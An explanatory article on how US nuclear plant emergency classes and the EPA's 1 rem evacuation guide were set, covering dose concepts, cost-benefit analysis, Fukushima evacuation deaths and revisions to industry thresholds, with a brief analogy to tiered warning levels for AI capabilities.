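# Nuclear emergency classes and projected offsite dose: how the thresholds are set, and what they suggest for AI capability warnings

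## What are the four emergency classes, and what does a protective action guide measure?

Nuclear power plants in the United States sort emergencies into four classes, which in rising order of severity are the Unusual Event, the Alert, the Site Area Emergency and the General Emergency. The plant's operator declares the class, and state and county officials use that declaration to decide how much of their own response to start. The operator can declare either of the two highest classes because of the state of the reactor (failed safety systems, damaged fuel, intruders in control of the building) or because of the radiation dose that people offsite would receive from a release. The benchmarks for that dose are the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Protective Action Guides (PAGs), the doses at which the agency recommends steps such as evacuating people or keeping them indoors.

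### What each class sets in motion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, publishes the definitions in *Emergency Classification*. The document groups events by their actual or possible effects and by the response they call for. An Unusual Event is a security threat or a problem that could make the plant less safe, and operations staff prepare to respond. An Alert is an actual or possible substantial loss of safety. Emergency personnel get ready, and offsite authorities receive current information on the plant. At a Site Area Emergency, staff fill the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation report to their duty stations. A General Emergency starts the protective actions for the public that planners chose in advance.

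So evacuation crews get into position at a Site Area Emergency, one class before the public may have to move. If a General Emergency followed within minutes, most of the benefit of positioning them early would be lost.

Most events that plants report do not fall into any of the four emergency classes, and the NRC handles them as routine. Research and test reactors use the same four class names as power plants, while fuel factories and other sites that handle nuclear materials use only two, Alert and Site Area Emergency. The same name can mean a different level of danger at different kinds of facility. At a fuel factory or other materials site, a Site Area Emergency means a possible release serious enough to need an offsite response to protect the public, which at a power plant would be a General Emergency.

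Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.47(b)(4) and Appendix E to Part 50 require each plant to use a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels. The bases of that scheme must "include facility system and effluent parameters" (eCFR, *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*), where an effluent is any gas or liquid that leaves the plant. The thresholds come from NEI 99-01, a guidance document by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025) endorses the document's latest revision.

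Endorsement makes the document one acceptable way to meet the regulation, but an operator may propose another. NEI (2024) kept the 2012 edition's dose thresholds for airborne releases, so plants using either edition start from the same numbers. The NRC may not issue an initial operating licence until it finds reasonable assurance that the plant and the surrounding authorities can and will protect people in a radiological emergency. State and county plans must base the minimum first response on the operator's information.

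Some of this may soon change because NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of reactor licensing on 1 July. It would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which the regulator judges more by results than by a prescribed list of contents. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for a review of the final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

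The control room works with emergency action levels, or EALs. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes EALs as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing a plant in an emergency class. A typical one is a reading on a named radiation monitor that stays above a listed value for 15 minutes. Engineers debate the right value years earlier, so during an event the person in charge only has to compare a reading with a table.

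### Dose, and the dose that nobody has received yet

Dose here means radiation received by the body, weighted for the harm it does. American regulators measure it in rem. One rem is 1,000 millirem (mrem), or 10 millisieverts in international units.

A cloud of radioactive gas and dust irradiates people from outside as it passes. It also gets into them, mostly through the lungs, and material inside the body goes on irradiating for as long as it stays there. Regulators add up the dose that such material will deliver over the following fifty years and count the whole sum at the moment of intake, under the name of committed dose. Total effective dose equivalent (TEDE) puts the two parts together:

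TEDE = dose from outside the body + committed dose from material inside it, weighted over the whole body

Suppose someone under the plume receives 0.3 rem from radiation outside the body and breathes in material that will deliver another 0.2 rem, after weighting, over the coming decades. That person's TEDE is 0.5 rem.

Radioactive iodine needs separate treatment because the thyroid collects it. A person who inhales it can receive several rem to the thyroid while the whole-body figure barely changes, since the thyroid counts for only a few per cent of the weighting. Thyroid committed dose equivalent (thyroid CDE) is the committed dose to the thyroid alone. In its 2017 manual, the EPA dropped its evacuation guide of 5 rem to the thyroid. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)*, which answers operators about that manual, notes that they may base the thresholds for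 the upper classes on TEDE or on thyroid CDE. It advises operators who use thyroid CDE to consider removing it if the local authorities adopt the new guidance.

Projected dose is the dose that a person would receive over a stated period if nobody took any protective action. Suppose a model projects 3 rem at a farmhouse downwind, but the family drives away before the plume arrives and receives almost no dose. A gap like that between the projected dose and the dose received may mean that the forecast was poor or that the evacuation worked, and the two are hard to tell apart from the dose records alone.

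The official definitions refer to the site boundary, the edge of the land that the operator controls. To calculate doses, each plant picks a dose receptor point, the distance or location it uses to separate onsite from offsite dose. The NRC accepts that this choice differs somewhat from site to site. The threshold applies to the dose at or beyond that point, whether or not anyone lives there.

### A guide for action

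EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017) defines a Protective Action Guide as the projected dose at which "a specific protective action to reduce or avoid that dose is recommended". The actions include evacuation, sheltering indoors, potassium iodide tablets (which fill the thyroid with ordinary iodine so it absorbs less radioactive iodine), longer-term relocation, substitute drinking water, and keeping contaminated food and milk away from people.

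Of these guides, only the one for evacuation and sheltering, which begins at a projected dose of 1 rem, is used in defining the emergency classes. The NRC told operators that they do not need action levels for potassium iodide, which it regards as a supplement, or for the drinking-water guide that the EPA added in 2017.

The EPA says its guides, including the 1 rem figure, do not represent "the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions" or set an acceptable level of risk for ordinary times. Officials may ask people to stay indoors even when the projected dose is below the guide, and the agency encourages any reasonable step that lowers the dose, even breathing through a handkerchief. Officials may also decide against evacuation when the projected dose is above the guide. They weigh the risk from radiation against the risk of the protective action itself. During an ice storm, for example,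 evacuating by road could be more dangerous than exposure to the plume.

The guide is not a legal dose limit for the operator either, so nobody breaks a rule when a projected dose passes 1 rem. EPA's *Protective Action Guides (PAGs)* reserves the guides for large-scale emergencies and does not change federal, state or local environmental standards. The NRC told operators that the 2017 manual is not a regulation, and that emergency programmes built on its 1992 predecessor remain acceptable.

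The protective action guide is advisory, but exceeding it can make a declaration mandatory. A plant must have a classification scheme, and the endorsed scheme ties the General Emergency to the guide. An operator who has written that scheme into the plant's emergency plan must therefore declare a General Emergency when the projected dose exceeds the guide. State and local officials then use their judgement to decide what the public should do. People who use the scheme as a model for other fields tend to picture only the mandatory declaration.

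### Two clauses, two kinds of tier

The NRC defines the two most serious emergency classes by both the plant's condition and the expected offsite dose. In a Site Area Emergency, events have caused or will likely cause "major failures of plant functions that protect the public", but any releases "are expected to remain below EPA PAG exposure levels beyond the site boundary". In a General Emergency, events have caused or will soon cause "substantial reactor core damage", radioactive material could escape uncontrolled, and releases can reasonably be expected "to exceed EPA PAG exposure levels beyond the plant site".

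Read literally, the dose clause for a Site Area Emergency only gives a ceiling that the release is not expected to exceed, so no operator could use it to declare an emergency. The industry guidance turns the clause into a trigger by having the operator declare when the dose exceeds one tenth of the protective action guide.

Under the action levels, an event has to meet only one of the two clauses in a definition, though the definitions don't make this clear. The NRC includes levels based on releases so that operators can classify events that the condition of the plant alone would not place in the right class. Operators also don't have to wait for a dose before declaring an emergency. The General Emergency definition covers attackers who deny the staff physical control of the plant, which may happen before anything has leaked. *Emergency Classification Levels*, from the emergency management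 agency of Limestone County, Alabama, describes the same class slightly more fully, as actual or imminent core damage or melting "with potential for loss of containment integrity". Under that wording, the emergency can begin while the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, is still intact.

The NRC describes the emergency classes in more than one way. Its glossary entry, *Emergency classifications*, defines them as "sets of plant conditions" that indicate levels of risk to the public, and does not mention dose. The longer definitions start from effects and consequences. Both descriptions are fair, but they emphasize different parts of the scheme.

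Those halves correspond to two ways of defining any warning level. A consequence-defined tier is set by the harm that people expect or measure outside the facility or system. A precursor-defined tier is set by conditions that come before harm, such as the loss of a safety barrier. The federal regulation requires plants to have both, because its phrase "facility system and effluent parameters" covers the plant's systems, where precursors appear, and the effluent, which carries harm offsite. Developers and governments that write warning levels for AI capabilities, above all for the automation of AI research, also have to decide whether to use expected harm, earlier conditions, or both.

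A consequence-defined tier can be declared before the consequence happens. For example, an operator can declare a General Emergency based on a projected dose while everyone offsite is still unharmed. The two kinds of tier differ in the quantity used to define their thresholds.

The threshold for a radiation monitor in a plant's exhaust stack belongs with the consequence-defined tiers, even though the monitor measures gas that has not yet reached anyone. As NEI explains, engineers set this threshold by starting from an offsite dose and calculating backwards with an assumed release and assumed weather. A low water level in the reactor vessel is a precursor, because it indicates that the fuel may soon lose its cooling, regardless of wind direction.

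## Why is evacuation considered at a projected dose of 1 rem?

The EPA chose 1 rem mainly by judging how much cancer risk people should bear in an emergency before officials move them. It then compared that risk with the cost and danger of evacuating. The calculations narrow the choice but don't determine the number on their own.

In the 1960s the Federal Radiation Council wrote the first protective action guides, for fallout from weapons tests that reached people through milk and other food. In 1980 the EPA published guides for a different hazard, exposure to the plume from a damaged reactor. Its *Manual of Protective Action Guides and Protective Actions for Nuclear Incidents* (1991), usually dated 1992 after its second printing, replaced the 1980 guides with a range of 1 to 5 rem.

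The projected dose covers only the first four days, but it includes exposure to material that settles on the ground as well as to the plume itself. The EPA chose four days as a reasonable estimate of the time officials need to take measurements and arrange a longer relocation if necessary.

### Three ceilings and a floor

The EPA set the guide by four principles:

1. Avoid acute effects, meaning illness that appears within two or three months and only above a certain dose.
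2. Keep the risk of delayed effects, mainly cancer and genetic disorders, below a level that protects the public adequately in an emergency and that officials can reasonably achieve.
3. Set the guide no higher than the balance of cost and collective risk justifies. If officials can reduce the risk further at an acceptable cost, they should.
4. Whatever the other principles imply, never let the protective action carry more risk than the dose it avoids.

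Acute effects, delayed effects and cost each limit how high the guide can be set. It also can't be set too low, because below some dose, evacuating is more dangerous than the radiation.

The upper limit set by acute effects is far above 1 rem. The EPA reviewed data on atomic bomb survivors, radiotherapy patients and laboratory animals, and estimated that a whole-body dose of about 300 rem received over a short time would kill half of those exposed. At 50 rem, fewer than 2 per cent would show early symptoms such as nausea. The agency set the upper limit at 50 rem for adults and 10 rem for fetuses.

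Severe intellectual disability caused by radiation before birth fits this scheme badly. Among children whose mothers were 8 to 15 weeks pregnant during the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, its rate rose roughly in proportion to dose. The EPA put the risk at about 4 in 1,000 per rem, more than ten times its figure for fatal cancer in the general population. It asked for special consideration of the fetus in those weeks, but still wanted officials to apply one guide to nearly everyone because separate guides would split families and complicate the response.

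### What 1 rem does to one person and to 10,000

The EPA used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The main evidence was the health record of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, whom researchers had followed for about forty years. Many of them received much more than 1 rem, so the risk estimate at 1 rem depends on the assumption of proportionality as well as on the data.

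The agency expressed the result per person-rem, which is the number of people multiplied by their average dose. It estimated 280 fatal cancers per million person-rem, with a possible range of 120 to 1,200, and rounded this to 3 in 10,000:

risk of fatal cancer = dose in rem × 0.0003

A person who receives 1 rem therefore has an added lifetime risk of 0.03 per cent. If 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, the expected result is three deaths over several decades, with a range of about one to twelve. About two nonfatal cancers and one genetic disorder across all later generations would also be expected. In 1982, about 19 of every 10,000 Americans died of cancer, so nobody could identify the three extra deaths from death records.

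The risk of evacuating can go into the same units if it is divided by the same coefficient:

equivalent dose in rem = chance of dying because of the evacuation ÷ 0.0003

Suppose an evacuation kills one in every 100,000 people who take part, which equals the risk of fatal cancer from about 0.03 rem. Among 10,000 evacuees, it would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, while a dose of 1 rem would cause three. The evacuation would have to be 30 times as deadly to cancel the benefit of avoiding 1 rem. The margin shrinks if the plume catches people on the road, because they still face the risk of the journey but avoid only part of the dose. The EPA concluded that at 1 rem the risk avoided is usually much greater than the risk from evacuation, though it acknowledged uncertainty in both estimates.

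### What it costs to go lower

The EPA estimated that an evacuation would cost $185 a person at the prices of the time. This covered four days away, a 100-mile round trip, food and shelter, lost income, and the wages of the people in charge. The agency then modelled severe accidents in which the fuel melts and the containment fails. In each case, it assumed that officials would evacuate everyone within two miles of the plant and everyone in a downwind wedge extending to where the projected dose falls to the chosen level.

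The table gives results for the middle of three accident categories, with a 90-degree wedge, light winds and strong sun. Each row shows what lowering the evacuation dose by one more step would add. The last column divides the cost per person-rem by 0.0003.

| Evacuation dose lowered | Extra cost | Extra dose avoided (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem | Cost per fatal cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
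| from 5 to 2 rem | $1.5 million | 12,800 | $120 | $0.4 million |
| from 2 to 1 rem | $6.7 million | 24,200 | $276 | $0.9 million |
| from 1 to 0.5 rem | $27.8 million | 50,500 | $550 | $1.8 million |

The cost per person-rem rises because evacuating people farther out costs the same $185 each but avoids less dose. The number of evacuees also rises. Dividing the total costs by $185 gives about 46,000 evacuees with a guide of 1 rem and about 196,000 with a guide of 0.5 rem.

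1 rem does not stand out in these figures, because the cost per person-rem roughly doubles with each further step and never jumps suddenly. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on the dollar value assigned to a person-rem. The same manual reprints guidance on contaminated food in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the health cost of one person-rem at about $200. The FDA also noted that the NRC used $1,000 when deciding whether to require extra reactor equipment. In this example, the step from 2 rem to 1 rem would not be worth its cost at $200 per person-rem, but even the step down to 0.5 rem would be at $1,000.

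The EPA therefore relied on the second principle, writing that its conclusion rests primarily on its judgement about acceptable levels of health risk in an emergency. Federal guidance for ordinary times advised that members of the public receive no more than 0.5 rem a year, apart from medical and natural sources. A 1 rem guide allows about twice that, once, when the alternative is to evacuate a whole district at short notice.

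### Why the range goes up to 5 rem

The range of 1 to 5 rem mostly reflects how the danger of evacuating varies with the people being moved and the conditions that day, rather than scientific uncertainty about radiation. Under normal conditions, the EPA wanted evacuation to start at 1 rem, and it thought evacuation below that level would seldom be justified.

The higher values apply when evacuation itself is riskier. People who cannot easily be moved, such as some patients in institutions, may be safer sheltering indoors at projected doses of up to 5 rem. The same applies to the general population in unusually hazardous conditions, such as severe weather or a second disaster. In those conditions, the limit for people who are hard to move rises to 10 rem. If officials decide against evacuation at 1 rem or more, they should always have people shelter.

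The EPA set no minimum dose for sheltering, which is cheap and low-risk, but it considered action below about 0.1 rem unreasonable. It also warned against relying on sheltering above 10 rem except in very unusual circumstances.

### The thyroid guide, from 1992 to 2017

The 1992 manual also set a separate evacuation guide for the thyroid at five times the whole-body figure, or 5 rem when evacuation starts at 1 rem. The EPA added it because the whole-body figure is based only on fatal cancers, and only about one thyroid cancer in ten is fatal. A dose of 5 rem to the thyroid would cause about 18 thyroid cancers among 10,000 people. Perhaps two would be fatal, but many of the other sixteen would still require surgery.

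When the EPA dropped the thyroid dose guide in 2017, the whole-body dose became the basis for decisions on evacuation and sheltering. The change also matters for plants that use a thyroid dose in their class thresholds. If the thyroid has a weight of 4 per cent in the whole-body dose, for example, inhaled iodine that gives the thyroid 25 rem adds only 1 rem to the total through the thyroid. Protecting the thyroid in an iodine-rich release therefore depends more on potassium iodide tablets, which the 1992 manual suggested considering at a thyroid dose of 25 rem or more.

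The principles changed less. The NRC's summary of the 2017 manual lists three: prevent acute effects, reduce the risk of chronic effects, and balance protection against other factors so that actions do more good than harm. The third now covers cost and the danger of the action itself, which had separate principles in 1992.

### When moving people does the harm

Fukushima is the most serious challenge to the EPA's comparison. After the 2011 accident, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. The nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city in that outer zone, all evacuated within about two weeks.

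Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, traced 715 people who had lived in five of these homes. The death rate after the earthquake was 2.68 times the rate before it. Of the 328 residents present on the day of the earthquake, 75 died within a year.

The homes differed widely. One had its own medical service and moved its residents once, with government help, and its mortality did not rise. Three others sent their residents 300 km or more without government support. The places that received them had only floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. The distance travelled made no measurable difference to mortality. Since every home in the study evacuated, Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effect of the evacuation from that of the earthquake.

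*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compared residents of three evacuated nursing homes in Minamisoma with residents of two homes in nearby Soma that did not evacuate. Over the first 90 days, survival fell about eight times as fast as before the disaster among the evacuated residents and about two and a half times as fast among those in Soma.

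Murakami and colleagues then compared the harm from evacuation and radiation in days of life lost. The 191 evacuated residents lost about 11,000 days in total, or 58 days each. If they had stayed and received 10 rem in the first year, they would have lost about 530 days to cancer, or less than three each. Including the 184 staff, who were much younger, raises the radiation loss at 10 rem to 5,800 days, still about half of what the residents lost from the evacuation. The researchers chose their assumptions to avoid exaggerating the evacuation risk or understating the radiation risk. They had no figures for how the evacuation affected the staff, or for how many residents would have died in a slower and better prepared move.

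This is strong evidence that a hurried evacuation can kill frail people, but weaker evidence against a guide of 1 rem. The residents avoided about 0.04 rem over the following 90 days by leaving when they did, so an official with an accurate projection and the EPA's guide would not have evacuated them for the dose alone. The homes were evacuated because people feared radiation, the reactors were unstable and supplies were running out. Staying without drugs or staff would also have harmed residents.

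The risk from a given dose depends heavily on age. The lifetime risks that Murakami and colleagues calculated for a dose of 2 rem imply that the chance of a fatal cancer per rem is just under 3 in 10,000 for a 50-year-old man, almost exactly the EPA's average. It is about 8 in 10,000 for a 20-year-old woman and about 0.6 in 10,000 for an 80-year-old woman. The older woman has far less to gain from leaving, and the journey is probably more dangerous for her. The 1992 manual allowed for this by setting higher values for people who are hard to move. However, its cost estimate assumed that everyone would be back after four days, so it did not account for months or years away from home.

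### The petition to the NRC

In June 2020, Thomas McKenna filed a petition about long displacement, asking the NRC to amend its rules so that protective actions in a General Emergency will likely do more good than harm. The NRC's notice *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (21 July 2025) closes the docket and takes all four of the petition's issues into the rulemaking process.

McKenna estimated that displacement after a General Emergency declaration may kill 12 times as many members of the public as the radiation would, and 15 times as many elderly residents of care homes. When a projected dose above the EPA guides triggers the displacement, he estimated 24 to 600 deaths among the public for every death that relocation prevents. These ratios need careful interpretation because relocation prevents very few radiation deaths when a release is small, which makes the ratio huge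 even if the evacuation kills few people.

Opponents told the NRC that the change would weaken protection. They pointed to thyroid cancer and to the greater sensitivity of women, children and fetuses, and argued that sheltering is too uncertain to replace evacuation. The NRC accepted that some groups are more sensitive, but replied that considering cancer risk without the health risk of the protective action would contradict the EPA's principles.

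The commission also rejected McKenna's claim that its guidance would lead to excess evacuations, citing its earlier studies, which had found that evacuations saved lives. Those studies had not covered prolonged displacement. A study that the NRC published in 2021 did, and it found excess deaths among susceptible groups. The NRC now agrees that prolonged displacement may cause more deaths than radiation exposure, especially among the elderly, but considers the size of the effect hard to estimate.

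On this evidence, reform would do better to target how long people are displaced and the care they receive during that time. A healthy family that leaves for four days to avoid 1 rem still seems to benefit overall. Moving nursing home residents to avoid the same dose seems poorly justified unless beds, staff and medicine are ready at the destination.

One commenter wanted the guide itself raised to 10 rem. By the EPA's coefficient, that dose would mean 30 fatal cancers among 10,000 people, compared with three at 1 rem. It also equals the agency's upper bound for fetuses. The NRC said the suggestion was outside the petition's scope and that only the EPA has the authority to revise the guides. In the notice, the NRC still treated the 2017 manual as current.

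### If the straight line is wrong

Every cancer figure so far depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose carries some risk. Under that model, the only reasons not to set the guide close to zero are the cost and danger of acting. If there were a threshold somewhere above 1 rem, an evacuation at 1 rem would prevent no cancers, so there would be no benefit to offset any deaths on the road.

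Smaller corrections to the risk estimate matter less, because they would not settle where the guide should be set. In 1992 the EPA expected its estimate to rise, and it had already used 4 in 10,000 per rem in a rule on air emissions. For the incidence of solid tumours, Murakami and colleagues followed international practice and halved the risk at low doses. Applied to the EPA's estimate of three deaths among 10,000 people, the first change would raise the number to four and the second would lower it to 1.5.

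Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, called the linear model "flawed", along with the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they meet the limits. It told the NRC to reconsider both. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the commission responded on 1 July 2026 by proposing to remove the ALARA language but keep the existing exposure limits, which are based on the linear model. A 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report had argued for raising the limits as well, while other experts warned against loosening protection.

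According to the law firm Pillsbury, the commission reasons that a duty to keep reducing doses, with no stopping point, can lead to subjective and overly conservative decisions. The proposal would instead require stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. Comments were due by 31 August 2026. Adopting the rule as proposed would not change the 1 rem evacuation guide, because the rule covers the NRC's own radiation standards and the guide belongs to the EPA.

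## How does the 1 rem guide set the thresholds for the emergency classes?

An operator declares a General Emergency when the projected dose at the dose receptor point passes the EPA's guide of 1 rem (1,000 mrem). For the two classes below it, NEI (2012) set the threshold at a tenth of the guide (Site Area Emergency) and a hundredth (Alert). It also gave each class a thyroid dose threshold five times as large.

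| Class | Whole-body dose (TEDE) above | Share of the guide | Thyroid dose above, where a plant uses one | Expected fatal cancers if 10,000 people received the whole-body dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 mrem | 1% | 50 mrem | 0.03 |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 mrem | 10% | 500 mrem | 0.3 |
| General Emergency | 1,000 mrem | 100% | 5,000 mrem | 3 |

The last column uses the EPA's 1992 risk estimate, so it assumes that cancer risk stays proportional to dose even at 10 mrem.

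Only the General Emergency threshold comes from weighing cancer risk against the cost and danger of evacuation. At 100 mrem nobody would evacuate, and the EPA thought even sheltering was unreasonable below about that dose. The lower thresholds are meant to get people and equipment ready, so they matter mainly for how much notice they give.

The General Emergency threshold is also the low end of the EPA's range of 1 to 5 rem, and it doesn't change even when bad weather leads officials to hold off evacuating.

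### Why a tenth and a hundredth?

Under the official definition of an Alert, any releases are expected to stay within small fractions of the guide, and one per cent is a fair reading of that. The ten per cent threshold for a Site Area Emergency has less support, because the definition of that class gives only an upper limit.

NEI set the two lower thresholds partly by considering what each dose would imply about the plant. In its view, a release big enough to give 100 mrem offsite is associated with the failure of systems that protect the public, which is the other half of the definition of a Site Area Emergency. A release that gives 10 mrem, the Alert threshold, is far above what the plant may discharge in normal operation, so it suggests a substantial loss of safety. NEI (2012), a summary of that year's changes, gives another reason: NEI wanted a more consistent progression from the Alert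 to the General Emergency, with thresholds at 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the guide.

Even steps do help when a release grows gradually. If the projected dose doubles every 15 minutes, it takes about 50 minutes to climb from 10 to 100 mrem and another 50 to reach 1,000. An evacuation crew that leaves for its duty station at the Site Area Emergency therefore has most of an hour before the projection reaches 1,000 mrem. But if the containment fails suddenly, the first projection may already be 3 rem. The operator then goes straight to a General Emergency, with no warning from the lower thresholds. This is one reason plants don't rely on dose alone.

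A wide gap also allows for error in the projection. If the projected dose is 200 mrem when the true figure will be 1,000, the operator has at least declared a Site Area Emergency and the crews are on duty. If the projection is more than ten times too low, it would not trigger even a Site Area Emergency for a true dose of 1,000 mrem.

Both arguments are reasons for wide steps, but not for a factor of ten in particular. With a factor of five, the notice in the first example would shrink from 50 minutes to about 35, and the tolerance for error would halve. That would be worse but still workable. Ten is a reasonable convention, with much less analysis behind it than the 1 rem threshold at the top.

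The NRC has accepted the thresholds without accepting the percentages as a general rule. NEI's drafting team listed attributes for each class, including doses above 1, 10 and 100 per cent of an EPA guide, to help decide which class each event belonged in. According to a footnote in NEI's 2012 edition, the NRC staff had not endorsed the list for any purpose, and an operator could not use it to justify changing an action level. The established definitions still took precedence. NEI removed the list in 2024, saying the industry no longer needed it.

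### From a multiple of the release limits to a dose

The thresholds for the two upper classes are older than the one for an Alert. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), the commission first gave operators guidance on action levels in a 1979 letter. In November 1980, it published fuller guidance, NUREG-0654, with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which reviews state and local governments' plans. An appendix to NUREG-0654 became the NRC's main standard for judging operators' schemes. It listed conditions that signal an emergency, but each operator had to work out the corresponding instrument readings.

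The industry then took over much of the drafting. Its 1992 methodology set the Site Area Emergency at 100 mrem and the General Emergency at 1,000 mrem. The 2008, 2012 and 2024 editions kept both figures, but the thresholds underneath them changed.

| Industry guidance | NRC endorsement | Unusual Event for a release | Alert for a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | August 1992 | twice the plant's release limits for 60 minutes | 200 times the limits for 15 minutes |
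| 2008 | February 2008 | twice the limits for 60 minutes | 200 times the limits for 15 minutes |
| 2012 | March 2013 | twice the limits for 60 minutes | 10 mrem |
| 2024 | September 2025 | none | 10 mrem |

Plants discharge small amounts of radioactive gas and liquid in normal operation, and the older thresholds use the limits on those discharges. A release many times above the limits meant that the plant had lost control of radioactive material. That loss of control, more than the size of the offsite dose, was the reason for declaring an emergency.

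The multiples do correspond to a dose, however. If the limit allows a release rate that would give someone at the boundary 500 mrem in a year, then 200 times the limit works out as follows:

500 mrem ÷ 8,766 hours × 200 = 11.4 mrem per hour

An hour at the old Alert level would therefore give about 11 mrem, close to the 10 mrem that replaced it, so judging by the numbers alone, the change looks like rounding.

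Plants calculated the upper and lower thresholds by different methods, so the thresholds could end up in the wrong order. For routine discharges, plants used a standard mix of radioactive material and the average weather over a year. An emergency dose calculation may assume different material and weather. If a plant's emergency method gives ten times the dose that its routine method gives for the same release, a release at 200 times the limits comes out at 114 mrem in an hour. A growing release would then reach the Site Area Emergency threshold before the Alert threshold.

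NEI reviewed different operators' action levels and concluded that the two classes could overlap or sit too close together. Expressing the Alert in the same units as the classes above it was meant to prevent this, while keeping a clear gap between the Alert and the Unusual Event. Operators may still have to adjust individual monitor values to keep the classes in order.

This change moved the Alert for a release from a tier defined roughly by precursors to one defined by consequences. Before 2012, an official who heard that a plant had declared an Alert because of a release knew that the plant had lost control of the release, but could infer little about the dose. Since then, plants have declared this kind of Alert based on the projected offsite dose. Other action levels can still trigger an Alert based on the condition of the plant, so the scheme as a whole still uses precursors.

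NEI applied similar reasoning to radiation inside the plant. Operators could previously declare an Unusual Event when the radiation level in an area rose to 1,000 times normal. NEI deleted this threshold in 2012 because the normal level in many areas is so low that a thousandfold rise would have little or no effect on running the plant safely.

NEI also made two smaller edits. It replaced "site boundary" with the site-specific dose receptor point in the upper thresholds, so that operators would use the same location to classify an emergency and to advise officials on protective action. It also simplified the wording that set the period over which dose was counted, which had been "the actual or projected duration of the release".

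That older wording shows that a class threshold and the EPA's guide can differ even when both are 1 rem. The guide covers four days and includes radiation from material on the ground. A two-hour release might give 0.8 rem while the plume passes and another 0.3 rem from the ground over the rest of the four days. The total of 1.1 rem is above the guide, but the dose during the release is below it. Whether an operator would declare a General Emergency based on the projection may depend on which doses the plant's model includes.

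### What a plant loses with the thyroid value

The thyroid doses in the first table follow the five-to-one ratio in the EPA's 1992 manual. Some states base their protective actions on the dose to a child's thyroid instead of an adult's, and NEI told plants in those states to adjust the thyroid thresholds to match.

The thyroid thresholds were based on a thyroid guide that the EPA dropped in 2017. For operators whose local authorities adopt the EPA's new manual, the NRC supplied reworded action levels without the thyroid value. It judged that removing the value would not make an emergency plan less effective. The endorsed schemes take their upper thresholds from the EPA's guides, which no longer contain a thyroid dose, so a scheme without one still follows them. The operator has to document its own analysis of the change, and needs approval in advance only if it finds that the plan would become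 less effective.

The two sets of thresholds give different results whenever the thyroid dose is more than five times the whole-body dose. In an extreme case, a release does nearly all its harm through inhaled iodine in the thyroid. If the thyroid again has a weight of 4 per cent, a thyroid dose of 5,000 mrem corresponds to a whole-body dose of only 200 mrem. The thyroid dose would have put the plant in a General Emergency, while the whole-body dose on its own calls for a Site Area Emergency. Without the thyroid value, the operator would not declare a General Emergency on projected dose until the thyroid dose reached 25,000 mrem, which would take a release five times as large. Noble gases in a real release would narrow the gap, because they add to the whole-body dose but have little specific effect on the thyroid.

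The NRC showed that the classes still match the guide, but it did not show that nothing changes for the public. Under the 2017 manual, officials may consider potassium iodide once the predicted thyroid dose to a child passes 5 rem. In the iodine example, that could happen during a Site Area Emergency, before the class that starts protective actions for the public. A state that hands out the tablets would benefit from tracking the predicted thyroid dose separately instead of waiting for the class to change.

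The new manual also changed how the whole-body dose is calculated. It adopted newer factors from the International Commission on Radiological Protection for converting an amount of inhaled material into a dose. The old and new factors can give different results for the same release and weather, so a county's model might show a dose above 1 rem while the plant's model shows one below it. The NRC did not require operators to switch, but recommended that they compare their models with those of the local authorities beforehand to find out how large the differences are and why they arise.

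The reworded Alert almost certainly contains a mistake. Its threshold is 10 mrem, but a note tells the engineers who calculate the monitor values to use a dose of 1,000 mrem. An engineer who followed the note would set the Alert reading a hundred times too high, the same as the reading for a General Emergency. The 2012 edition has 10 mrem in the same place.

### The 2024 edition

NEI kept both the whole-body thresholds and the thyroid values in the standard wording of its latest revision, and added notes for developers on the 2017 manual. The largest change to the release thresholds is in the lowest class, the Unusual Event. Under the new edition, a release that exceeds twice the plant's limits for an hour is no longer grounds for declaring one.

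NEI argues that such a release is a very minor loss of control, which the plant's own radiation and chemistry staff can find and assess without starting the emergency plan. The operator may still have to report it to the NRC under the ordinary rules. NEI wrote that the lowest threshold for declaring an emergency over a release should be the Alert, at 10 mrem.

The doses support this. By the same arithmetic, an hour at twice the limit gives about 0.11 mrem, which carries a lifetime cancer risk of roughly 1 in 30 million on the EPA's estimate. The step from the old lowest threshold to the Alert dose was also far larger than the steps above it, a factor of about 90 rather than ten.

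However, the deleted threshold served mainly to warn of problems at the plant, rather than to limit dose. An uncontrolled release can be the first visible sign that equipment or procedures have begun to fail, and the NRC's definition of an Unusual Event covers problems that could make a plant less safe. Offsite officials who used to learn of such a release through an emergency declaration may now learn of it through a routine report, or later. On balance, the deletion seems sound, provided that the action levels based on plant conditions catch the failures that matter. After the deletion, every remaining threshold for a gaseous release to the environment is based on offsite dose.

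NEI made two related changes for practical reasons. The first removed a provision in the 2012 edition that let operators declare an Alert when analysis of a liquid sample pointed to more than 10 mrem offsite. Staff would probably have to collect the sample in the field and take it to a laboratory, which can take several hours, but the regulations give an operator 15 minutes to assess an emergency condition. NEI also argued that a liquid release could hardly reach that dose after dilution unless the fuel was already damaged, in which case the plant would have met another action level. Under the second change, radiation that blocks access to equipment needed for normal operation or shutdown leads to an Unusual Event instead of an Alert, because the response does not need the full emergency organisation.

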